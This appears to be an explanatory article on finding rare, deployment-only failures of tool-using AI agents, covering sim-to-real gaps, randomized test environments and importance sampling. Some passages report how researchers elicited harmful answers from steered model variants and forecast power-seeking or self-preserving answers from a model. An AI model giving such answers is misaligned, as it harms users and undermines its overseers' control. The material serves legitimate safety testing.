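# Randomized and adversarial test environments for finding AI agent failures that appear only in deployment

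## Why an agent can pass its tests and fail in use

A software agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading their results, such as tools that search a database, send an email, edit a file or move money. The agent's environment is everything it reads or acts on during a run, including tools, files, users and the network services behind the tools. Before release, developers usually test an agent in a simulated environment, where mistakes do no real harm and they can repeat tasks as often as they like. A deployment-only failure is one that occurs in real use but did not in those tests.

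Large developers have such failures too. In spring 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively agreeable. OpenAI wrote afterwards that its offline evaluations "generally looked good" and that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Although GPT-4o was acting as a chatbot rather than a tool-using agent, agents pose the same problem, and their mistakes can also change bank balances and databases.

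### A refund paid twice

The following example is invented, and so are its numbers. An agent at an online shop issues refunds through a payment service. Normally the agent calls the refund tool, the service pays the customer, and a confirmation comes back. In 1 run in 1,000 the service makes the payment but the confirmation never arrives, and the agent sees only a timeout error. Usually the agent then looks up the payments on the order, finds the refund and stops. In 5% of the runs with a timeout it sends the refund again without checking, and the customer gets the money twice. The failure rate is

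1/1,000 × 5/100 = 1/20,000.

After a timeout, an agent cannot tell whether the call failed before it ran, is still running, or has finished without the result being visible yet (Liu, Liu and Lu 2026, *RetryBench*). Sending the request again completes the task in the first case and risks a duplicate in the other two. Payment companies guard against duplicates with an idempotency key, a label that the client attaches to a request. Stripe, for example, saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns it for any repeat (Stripe, *Idempotent requests*). The invented service lacks this protection. A 5% rate of careless retries is realistic for such services. In a simulation in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li 2026), frontier models duplicated an action after a lost confirmation in 0.5% of episodes, and weaker models did so in 18%.

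If a simulated payment service never times out, the developer will never see the double payment, however many tests they run. If it times out as often as the real service, the double payment can occur, but a test of a few hundred runs will probably miss it. In deployment, a shop that handles 20,000 refunds a day will pay about one customer twice every day.

### Where a test can differ from real use

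In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, the standard mathematical description of an environment is the partially observable Markov decision process. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model agents. The environment has a state *s*, which the agent cannot see directly. When the agent takes an action *a*, a transition function P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) gives the probability of each possible next state. An observation function O(*o* | *s*, *a*) gives the probability of each thing the agent might read, and a reward function R(*s*, *a*) scores the step. The agent's policy π(*a* | *h*) gives the probability of each action after a history *h* of observations, actions and rewards. In the refund example, the hidden state includes whether the payment went through. The 5% comes from the policy,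 since the agent can respond differently to identical histories.

A simulation can differ from reality in four parts of this description: what the agent observes, which actions it has, how the environment responds, and what counts as success. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau et al., 2025) sorts the causes of failure by these four parts for robots, traffic signals and other systems that learn in simulators. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) applies the same scheme to software agents.

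Simulators often give a robot complete, clean observations, but a real robot has noisy sensors and a partly blocked view. Software agents similarly encounter typos, irrelevant text, faulty speech transcripts and languages that the tests left out. Liu and colleagues' main example comes from tests by Luo and colleagues in which users wrote in several languages while the tools expected values in a fixed form, usually English. The models often understood the request and picked the right tool, but then filled in a value in the user's language, which made the call invalid. GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% in English to 28.5% in Chinese, and the rate for the open-weight model Qwen3-Next-80B rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. All five models compared made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, although Igbo is much rarer in training text, so poor comprehension is unlikely to be the main cause.

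A software agent acts through the tools it is given. A test may provide a few tools with clearly separate jobs, while a company's real system has several that overlap or have nearly the same name. Liu and colleagues suggest adding decoy tools that share the correct tool's name but have empty or wrong parameter descriptions, to check whether an agent chooses by name alone.

The environment's response can differ between testing and deployment even when the state and action are the same. Simulated tools tend to respond immediately and in full, while real services time out, limit the number of requests, or return half of a data file. The lost confirmation in the refund example is one such difference.

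Tests also define success more narrowly than users do. Liu and colleagues complain that agents learn to maximize accuracy and ignore delay and cost. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people disagree with a test about whether an agent succeeded. In the study, 451 people played the customers in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a program compares the final state of a database with the expected one. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures to be successes, and 33% of those marked as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. A careless definition of success could also hide the double refund, because an agent that paid twice would pass if the program checked only that the customer got the money.

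### The sim-to-real gap

Da and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap of a policy π as

G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π),

where ψₛ is a score in simulation and ψᵣ is the same score in reality. The score can be anything that measures performance, provided that testers calculate it identically in both places. When a higher score is better, a positive gap means that the simulation flattered the agent.

Zhou and colleagues' study provides numbers for the formula. It kept the agent and the 165 tasks fixed and changed only who played the customer. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with language models, a gap of up to 14.2 percentage points. The simulated customers volunteered details early, stayed polite and seldom objected to mistakes. The people in the study were also role-playing, so the gap could be larger or smaller for customers with their own money at stake.

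Agents succeeded less often with four simulators specially trained to imitate users than with real people, which makes the gap negative. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complex role instructions, not to greater realism. A gap near zero is therefore weak evidence of a good simulation, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

Average success is also a poor score for finding rare failures. Suppose the refund agent succeeds in every simulated run and the double payment is its only failure in reality. If its real success rate is 99.995%, the gap is only 0.005 percentage points, which is easy to miss. If a tester instead applies the same formula to the number of double payments per million runs, the score is 0 in simulation and 50 in reality, which makes the problem easy to see.

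### Failures of scale and failures of context

A context-dependent failure occurs only under a particular condition, or combination of conditions, in the environment. The language error, for example, occurs only when the user writes in a language such as Chinese. No number of English runs would reveal it, but a few dozen runs with such a user would, because the error is so common in them.

A scale-dependent failure appears only with many runs, long runs or many agents. The number of runs matters when a failure is rare. If an agent mistypes an amount once in 50,000 refunds, with no traceable pattern, testers can expose the error only by adding runs, not by changing the environment.

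The length of a run matters partly because small risks add up. An agent that handles 200 refunds in one session, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of a double payment, has a chance of about 1% of making at least one:

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01.

Long runs can also introduce new faults, for instance when the record of an earlier refund drops out of the text the model can still read. With several agents, failures may come from how they interact. Two agents working through the same queue could see the same unpaid refund and both pay it, though either would have behaved correctly alone. Li, Jin and colleagues judge existing simulation environments inadequate for multi-agent settings.

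The double refund depends on both context and scale. It happens only when a payment succeeds but its confirmation is lost, and even then in only one run in 20. A tester who drops every confirmation will see it about a thousand times as often as the usual once in 20,000 runs, but must first think to test that case.

### Three ways to widen a test

Robotics and reinforcement learning have three methods that rely less on the designer's foresight.

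Domain randomization means drawing an environment's settings at random from wide ranges for each run. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used it to train a robot's vision system on simulated images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. They hoped the real world would look to the system like one more variation. For the refund agent, the settings might include the timeout rate, the delay before a reply and the wording of the customer's message.

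In procedural generation, a program builds whole environments or tasks from a random seed, a number that lets it rebuild the same environment later. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) presents 16 video games with a practically endless supply of levels made this way. A generator for the refund agent could produce complete shops, each with its own products, customers and refund rules.

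Adversarial environment design means choosing or learning environments in which the agent does badly. Searching for the lowest score tends to produce impossible environments, such as a payment service that never works. To avoid this, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, searched for high regret, the gap between the best achievable score in an environment and the agent's score. A payment service that loses its confirmations could produce high regret for a careless agent, because a careful agent can still score well.

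Researchers developed all three largely to train agents, so their value for testing has to be shown separately. Training works if the agent later does well in the real world, however unrealistic the training environments were. Tobin and colleagues, for example, deliberately used textures that no real table has. A tester needs to find failures that would really happen, and preferably estimate how often. An agent may break down in a bizarre random environment and still be safe in use, or pass 10,000 random environments without ever meeting a lost confirmation.

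Procedural generation has the strongest precedent as a testing method, because Cobbe and colleagues built their games to evaluate agents as well as to train them. However, they measured the average score on levels the agent had not seen in training, which gives little information about a failure that occurs once in 20,000 runs.

### The proposal to treat agent evaluation as a sim-to-real problem

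Liu and colleagues argue that people who build software agents are "reinventing the wheel" when they treat unreliability in deployment as new. They want the field to adopt the four-part description as a common vocabulary and build standard stress tests around it. Each test would make controlled changes to one part of the environment and report how far performance falls. A tester might add typos that leave the correct action unchanged, make the first tool call fail to see whether the agent recovers, or offer redundant tools with hidden fees. For training, they recommend domain randomization and grounded action transformation, a robotics technique that would here learn to correct simulated tool results so that they resemble real ones.

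The paper is a research agenda with no new experiments. Its evidence that the gaps exist comes from other people's studies, and it leaves open whether the robotics remedies work on software agents. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark and training method for tool-using agents, starts from the same analogy. It argues that software agents face noisy text, misleading tool descriptions and unreliable tools, just as robots face sensor noise and variable motors. Training agents on a wider range of these text and tool problems, it argues, should leave fewer surprises for deployment.

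The analogy is sound for sorting causes but less certain to suggest remedies. An engineer can sample friction or brightness from a plausible range, but there is no such range for what a customer might write or how two companies' software might misinterpret each other's messages. The difference is one of degree, since Dennis and colleagues warned that listing every relevant edge case could be impossible even for a warehouse robot.

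Liu and colleagues also leave open whether larger models close the gaps without special training. They consider the most important open problem for benchmarks to be designing tests that combine perturbations as they occur together in reality, at a manageable cost. A test needs this sort of combination to catch the double refund. The simulated service must sometimes lose a confirmation, and the scoring program must count the payments.

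## Theory: how many tests it takes to find a rare failure

Even if a simulated payment service loses confirmations as often as the real one, testers will see the double refund only if they run the test enough times.

### The chance of seeing a failure at least once

If a failure has probability *p* in each run, a run avoids it with probability 1 − *p*. When the runs are independent, all *n* of them avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

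1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For the double refund, *p* is 1/20,000, and 1,000 ordinary runs find it about 5% of the time. Setting the expression to 0.95 and solving for *n* gives the number of runs for a 95% chance:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

That is about 60,000 runs. A million real refunds would result in about 50 double payments, since the expected number of failures is the number of runs times *p*.

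By the same approximation, a tester who sees no failures in *n* runs can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean 60 failures a day at a shop that handles 20,000 refunds a day.

Measuring how often a failure occurs takes many more runs than finding one example. *Monte Carlo*, a lecture on sampling methods (Owen, 2018), shows that estimating a failure rate *p* with a standard error of 10% of its true value takes about 100/*p* runs. For the double refund, that is about two million runs.

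These calculations assume that runs are independent. Suppose an agent always mishandles one kind of customer message, which makes up 1 in 1,000 messages. A thousand runs with a fresh message each time have a 63% chance of including that kind, but if the runs reuse 10 messages 100 times each, the chance falls to 1%. Repeated runs help measure how often the agent errs in a given situation, but finding the situations that make it err requires varied tests.

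In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) tested four language models on about 90 safety and security prompts, running each prompt first 3 times and then 100 times. For every model, the share of prompts with no observed failure was lower with 100 repetitions. Broadwater predicts the number of incidents by multiplying the measured failure rate by the expected number of queries, and warns that correlated responses would make the uncertainty look smaller than it is.

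The prediction also depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Google's Gemma 3N failed about 4 times as often as OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B when only harmful answers counted, 11 times as often when failures to refuse counted too, and 2.5 times as often when gibberish counted as well. Broadwater found that estimates settled after 20 to 50 repetitions per prompt, but these models failed on at least several percent of responses. Fifty repetitions would almost never reveal a failure that occurs once in 20,000 runs.

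### Making the rare condition common

A tester who makes the service lose its confirmation in every run raises *p* from 1/20,000 to 1/20. By the same formula, a 95% chance of seeing a double payment then takes 59 runs instead of 60,000.

Domain randomization can do nearly as well without the tester singling out the lost confirmation as suspicious, though the tester still has to include this kind of timeout among the settings to randomize. If the simulator draws the timeout's probability anew for each run, anywhere from 0 to 100%, half the runs will have one on average. The agent then pays twice in 1 run in 40, and 119 runs are enough.

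Of course, 1 in 40 is not the real failure rate. Importance sampling recovers the real rate by giving less weight to failures in situations that the test made too common. Let *x* be the situation in a run, P(*x*) its probability in real use and Q(*x*) its probability in the test. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the agent fails in the run and 0 if it does not. The real failure rate is the sum of P(*x*)*f*(*x*) over all situations. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

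μ = Σ P(*x*) *f*(*x*) = Σ Q(*x*) · [P(*x*)/Q(*x*)] · *f*(*x*).

The right-hand side is an average over test situations, in which each failure has the weight P(*x*)/Q(*x*). A tester can therefore estimate μ from *n* test runs by

μ̂ = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*x*ᵢ) · P(*x*ᵢ)/Q(*x*ᵢ).

Suppose the confirmation gets lost in half of 10,000 test runs, but in only 1 in 1,000 runs in reality. A run with a lost confirmation has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and any other run has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. The agent pays twice in about 250 of the 5,000 runs with a lost confirmation. The estimated rate of double payment is therefore 250 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 1/20,000, which is the true rate.

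| How often the test loses the confirmation | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing a double payment | Runs to measure its rate with a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| As in reality, 1 run in 1,000 | 60,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Half the runs | 119 | 3,900 |
| Every run | 59 | 1,900 |

The last row looks best only because the example has a single cause of failure. Suppose the agent also mistypes the amount in 1 of every 50,000 refunds, with or without a timeout. If half of 10,000 runs have a forced timeout, the 5,000 without one will probably contain no such mistake, and the estimate will omit mistyping almost entirely. If one of those 5,000 runs does contain the mistake, its weight of 1.998 adds about 1/5,000 to the estimate, ten times the true rate of mistyping. Forcing timeouts therefore helps to measure the failures they cause but is of little use for measuring others.

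Changing many settings at once makes the weights more uneven. Owen gives the example of estimating the chance that a software project with ten tasks of random length takes more than 70 days. This happened twice in 10,000 ordinary simulations. Making all ten tasks four times as long on average gave 10,000 weighted results that were only as informative as about five ordinary ones, because a single result carried 43% of the total weight. Lengthening only the four tasks that determine the finishing date reduced the variance about 1,200-fold compared with ordinary simulation. Domain randomization varies everything it can, which helps to find failures but makes it harder to calculate their real frequency.

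The weights also require P(*x*), the real frequency of each situation. A payment company can read its timeout rate from its logs. If the true rate is 1 in 200 and the tester assumes 1 in 1,000, the estimated failure rate will be five times too low. Testers usually have no such figure for the wording of customers' messages, so they can report how often the agent fails with a given message but not how often it will fail in use.

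### Situations the test cannot produce

The importance sampling estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, if Q(*x*) is above zero wherever P(*x*)*f*(*x*) is above zero. This means the test must be able to produce every real situation in which the agent can fail. A test generator's support is the set of situations it produces with non-zero probability. The sum leaves out failures outside the support, so the estimate is too low, on average, by exactly the amount those failures add to the real failure rate.

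If a simulator produces many timeouts but no payment was made in any of them, resending is harmless. The chance of a double payment in each run is then zero, and so is the chance of seeing one in *n* runs, 1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ. After a million clean runs, the tester would conclude that the failure rate is below 3 in a million. That is true of the simulator, but the payment service's actual rate is 50 in a million, and more runs in the same simulator would only make the tester more confident in the wrong estimate.

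Drawing a fixed share of the test runs, say a tenth or a half, from the ordinary distribution guards against accidental gaps, because every situation in the ordinary simulation can still come up. Owen shows that if this share is α, no weight can exceed 1/α. Sampling this way cannot add a situation that the simulation lacks, such as a payment that succeeds and then times out.

Even when a type of failure has a non-zero probability of being sampled, that probability may be too small for the tests to find it. Some methods use the failures already found to choose where to test next. Uesato and colleagues, for example, trained a model on past failures to predict new ones. Owen tried a method of this kind on a system that fails when either of two quantities becomes too large. The method found one of the two types of failure, concentrated its samples there, and underestimated the failure rate by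 about half. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage. The results look stable until a test finds a failure of the neglected type, which then has an enormous weight in the estimate.

### Combinations of conditions

Many failures occur only when several conditions are present together. Suppose a test environment has 20 on/off settings, such as whether the confirmation arrives late, whether the customer writes in Chinese, and whether two tools have similar names. If the simulator flips a fair coin for each setting, a particular combination of three settings, such as these three all being on, has a 1 in 8 chance of occurring in each run. The chance that it never occurs in *n* runs is (7/8)ⁿ.

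There are 1,140 ways to choose three of the 20 settings and eight on/off patterns for each choice, which makes 9,120 combinations. The chance that at least one is missing after *n* runs is at most 9,120 × (7/8)ⁿ, so 91 runs produce every combination with at least 95% probability. If each setting were independently on in 1% of real runs, any given three would all be on in one real run in a million.

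Larger combinations take far more runs to cover. A specific pattern of ten settings occurs in 1 run in 1,024, so producing it with 95% probability takes about 3,070 runs. Producing every ten-way pattern takes about 22,600 runs. Adding more settings increases the number of runs much less. If each of the 20 conditions could be on or off separately at each of 30 steps, there would be 600 settings, but 169 runs would still cover all three-way combinations.

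That last figure is optimistic for an agent, because with a fault at every other step, the agent may never reach step 25, and one fault may hide another. For example, a payment service that is down cannot also make a payment and lose the confirmation. Testers may have to switch on only a few faults at a time, which lowers the chance of any particular combination.

Even when a run produces a combination, the agent may not fail. If it fails in 1 of 20 runs with a particular three-way combination, the chance of finding the failure in the 91 runs is only 43%, and raising it to 95% takes 478 runs. For a ten-way combination, a 95% chance takes about 61,000 runs, roughly as many as for the double refund in ordinary testing.

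For conventional software, the best-known evidence on how large the combinations need to be comes from studies at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted the conditions needed to trigger failures in several kinds of software. Testing all pairs of settings would have exposed 97% of the faults in 109 recalls of medical devices, and the most complex fault needed four conditions. In an early web browser and web server, more than 70% of the failures needed only one or two conditions, and none needed more than six. They also found no failure that needed more than six conditions in 329 error reports from a NASA data system.

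Faults in two kinds of released product, medical devices and commercial operating systems, were if anything easier to trigger than faults in software still under development, which included the browser, the server and the NASA system. The researchers had expected faults in released products to need rarer combinations, since testing should have removed the easy ones. If the same holds for software agents, many deployment-only failures need only a simple condition that nobody included in the test.

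Testing combinations of up to six conditions may not always be enough. Only 109 of 342 device recalls had enough detail to analyze, and complicated faults may be harder to describe. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing*, a 2020 study of train-control software, suggested that faults can involve more conditions than earlier studies reported, and that testing all four-way combinations might not be enough. That software's behavior also depended on timing and continuous values. Kuhn and colleagues had warned that their approach may work less well where failures depend on the order of events, as agent failures often do. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends testing all four-way to six-way combinations but notes that this does not guarantee finding every defect.

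Testers who know the list of settings can cover their combinations in fewer tests than random choice would need. A covering array is a set of tests in which every combination of values for a given number of settings occurs at least once. For 20 settings with ten values each, Kuhn and colleagues cite a tool that covers all pairs in 180 tests, while random choice would need about 1,280 tests for a 95% chance of covering them. But a covering array may contain each combination only once, which is enough to find a fault only if the combination triggers it every time. An agent that fails in 1 of 20 runs with that combination would usually pass.

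*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on whether language models also fail under simple conditions. It tested three small models on about 100,000 variants of each of nine school mathematics problems, generated by changing names and numbers. Failures often clustered around a single value. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of GPT-OSS-20B's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

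Kim and colleagues used this clustering to learn which values to test more often, then corrected the results by importance sampling. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling. In that case, the model answered each problem 16 times and the majority answer counted, which removes random slips and leaves consistent errors. With 4 answers per problem, the method needed only 1.06 times fewer runs for the same model and problem. An agent that issues a refund acts once, with no majority vote, so this method would help less with errors such as the careless retry.

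### Rare outputs from the model itself

Testers can make timeouts more frequent, but this doesn't change how often the agent responds carelessly to a given timeout. If a model errs once in a million identical situations, testers need either a great many repetitions to observe the error or a version of the model that errs more often.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed how much a few repetitions can miss. They gave five small models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the safety training. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

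To avoid 10,000 repetitions, they built an unsafe version of each model that often gives harmful answers, by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations (activation steering). Importance sampling then weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. To satisfy the support condition, they could mix in some of the original model, so that any answer the original can give remains possible. The estimates matched those from brute-force repetition but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

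They also had another language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. The smallest estimates are uncertain, because 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to confirm a probability of 1 in a million. The high probabilities were easy to check, and ordinary sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers sooner.

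A failure probability therefore applies only to one exact wording of a prompt. Repeating that prompt ten thousand times can give a precise estimate, but users may never type it. If tool-using agents are similarly sensitive to wording, the 5% failure rate in the refund example might be 0.01% after one error message and 50% after another. Measuring the agent's failure rate would require many wordings as well as many repetitions.

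Long runs are a further difficulty because the weight of an answer is the product of the weights of its tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% in the same direction at every token, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues try to control this while adjusting the model's parameters to make the failure more common. They tested the method on more than 300 kinds of rare output, some as rare as one in a billion, whose true probabilities they could establish independently. In one group of tests, for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain repetition, even counting the computation used for the adjustment. With GPT-2 Small, estimates from 128 samples were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of repetitions,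 on average across events of that rarity. The models had at most 2.6 billion parameters, and the events were properties of generated text, not mistakes in using tools.

Other methods avoid the weights. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but repeatedly shift effort to unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blend a model with a less safe variant in varying proportions. They measure the failure rate for blends that fail often and extend the trend to the original model. On the small model Qwen 3 4B, this method needed up to 30 times fewer runs than plain repetition to identify which requests would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts.

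A reader's comment on the post points out that the estimated rate can be far too low if the unsafe variant and the original model fail in different ways. For example, the variant might insult users with one word while the original, on the rare occasions when it is rude, usually uses another. Similarly, testing an agent variant that carelessly repeats refunds might reveal little about how often the original agent sends refunds to the wrong customer.

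### Forecasting from a small sample

Importance sampling relies on counting failures, so some tests must fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measure each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behavior. A thousand queries may all pass and still have different elicitation probabilities, and the highest of these indicate how high the probabilities would get in a larger set of queries.

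The method first converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score *z* = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that at the high end the fraction S(*z*) of queries scoring above *z* often follows

log S(*z*) ≈ *az* + *b*.

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of *n* queries in deployment, they set S(*z*) to 1/*n*, solve for *z* and convert it back to a probability.

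Suppose, for example, that 1 test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and 1 in 1,000 has at least 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). A tenfold increase in queries shrinks the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If this trend continues, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%, both far higher than the probability for any of the thousand test queries.

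For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They measured how likely four Anthropic models were to give a specific harmful answer to each query. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Across all the experiments, the forecasts covered up to 1,000 times as many queries as the sample.

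A second experiment is closer to deployment-only failures in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with system prompts (instructions that set up a model for a particular job) for many different jobs and personalities, to see how likely it was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such answers were off by 0.05 on average. They acknowledge that these answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended situations.

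The forecast assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, as they did in both experiments. That assumption can fail in real deployment, because attackers adapt their queries and users find new purposes for a model. Comparing the forecast with larger sets of generated queries is also a weaker check than comparing it with real traffic. For the refund agent, if no paid refund timed out in the simulated orders, every order would have a double-payment probability of zero. The score for a probability of zero is minus infinity, so there would be no line to extend.

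A test can miss rare prompts even when it draws from the same distribution as deployment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a kind of prompt that makes up 1 in 100 million. A test with a million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment with ten billion would contain about 100. The straight line then describes only the common prompts, so the forecast can be far too low.

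They found such errors in practice. On toxic prompts from real users, the forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven language models they tested. In one example, chosen for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to only 2,050 was about 60 times too low. To reduce these errors, they propose fine-tuning the model so that its worst cases follow the line more closely. In a small grid world where an agent had to avoid rare traps, this reduced the forecast's squared error 14-fold. But the training needs examples of the rare traps, so it cannot help with a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

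Angell and colleagues made forecasts from their own estimates, which count any harmful answer instead of one fixed sentence. They used 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests to predict how likely the rest were to include a request above a given level of risk, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the rewordings at random, and there were 25 versions of each request, so almost every request in the second group had another version of itself in the first. New users' requests may not have such a close match.

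## Experiments with robots and games: randomized and procedurally generated environments

Robotics researchers can run the same policy in simulation and on a physical machine, so they can measure directly how much a randomized simulation helps and where it falls short. Video games have no physical counterpart, but researchers can easily use them to test an agent on thousands of levels it has never played.

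### The domain randomization procedure

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. Their experiment followed the usual steps:

1. Choose the settings to vary. They chose 95, including the mass of each part of the arm, the puck's friction, the time between actions and the noise in the sensors.
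2. Set a range for each. The masses, for example, ran from a quarter of their default values to four times those values.
3. Draw a value for every setting at the start of each run. Most values then stayed fixed until the run ended, but the sensor noise and the time between actions also varied from step to step.
4. Let the policy act. In training, the results serve to improve the policy. In testing, the tester only records them.
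5. Run the finished policy on the real machine.

Training looks for the policy π with the highest average score over the random environments,

J(π) = E_μ [ E ( Σₜ r(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) | π, μ ) ],

where μ stands for the settings drawn for a run and the inner average is over everything that can happen under those settings. A policy can have a high average and still fail badly under a few of them. *SPiDR* (2025), a method for safe transfer from simulation to real robots, starts from a related problem: a policy that respects its safety limits on average across random simulators may still break them on the real machine.

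### Results on real robots

Tobin and colleagues trained their vision system on randomized simulated images, which also included up to ten distracting objects on the table. They tested the system on 480 real photographs of eight simple shapes. Its average error in locating the shapes was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated training images. That was accurate enough for a robot to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts on a cluttered table.

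Retraining the system without distracting objects hardly changed its error for an object alone on the real table, which went from 1.3 to 1.5 cm. With other objects on the table, however, the error rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Tests with only one object on the table would have missed this context-dependent failure.

Peng and colleagues' best policy moved the real puck to within 7 cm of the target in 89% of 28 trials. It had a memory of earlier steps, which let it adjust to the particular arm and puck. Among policies without memory, one trained with randomization succeeded in 67% of 12 trials, and one trained with fixed settings failed all 10.

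To see which settings mattered, Peng and colleagues trained more policies with memory, holding one kind of setting fixed for each. Success on the real arm fell to 64% with fixed masses, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed time between actions, and 25% without sensor noise. Leaving out variation in the robot's controller and sensors therefore did more harm than leaving out variation in the object it was pushing. The designer of a simulated shop could make a similar mistake by modeling the orders in detail but leaving out the payment service's delays.

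Randomization can also prepare a policy for conditions that nobody simulated. When the researchers attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, which changed how it slid, the best policy still succeeded in 91% of trials.

### Ranges that widen automatically

Choosing 95 ranges by hand is laborious, and the right ranges can change with the hardware. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI used an algorithm to choose the ranges during training, a method they called automatic domain randomization.

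Training starts in a single simulated environment, which for the hand was based on measurements of the real robot. The algorithm repeatedly picks one setting, fixes it at the lower or upper end of its current range, and draws the others at random. Once it has enough results for that end, it averages them and moves the end outward if the average is above an upper threshold, or inward if the average is below a lower one. The ranges therefore widen only as fast as the policy improves. By the end of training, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s², compared with a real value of about 9.8.

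The main task was to solve a Rubik's cube with one robot hand. Ordinary software worked out the solution, so the hard part was turning the cube without dropping it. Each of the ten trials used the same sequence of 43 moves. A policy trained for two weeks with hand-chosen ranges completed 1.8 moves on average, and one trained for the same time with automatic ranges completed 3.8. The best policy, trained for months with automatic ranges, completed 26.8. It got through at least half the sequence in six trials and all of it in two. In these trials, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. When the policy had only cameras, it never finished the sequence.

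The months of training amounted to about 13,000 years of simulated experience, on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. Part of the benefit came from widening the ranges gradually. Akkaya and colleagues also trained new policies on the simpler task of turning a block to a requested orientation, with the ranges fixed from the start, and the policies with wider ranges learned more slowly. Overly wide ranges cause a different problem in testing, where they waste runs on conditions that never occur.

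Akkaya and colleagues also tested changes in the middle of a run. In 10,000 simulated trials, they redrew the physical settings after the hand had flipped the cube 10 times, and again after 30 flips. Each change made the policy slower and more likely to fail until it adjusted. It failed more often after these changes than after the researchers erased its memory and left the physics alone, probably because it kept acting as if the old physics applied. A test that draws its settings only at the start of each run would miss failures like these. For example, it would miss the failures of an agent that starts a task while a payment service is working normally and is still on the task when the service begins to lose confirmations.

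### What the theory requires

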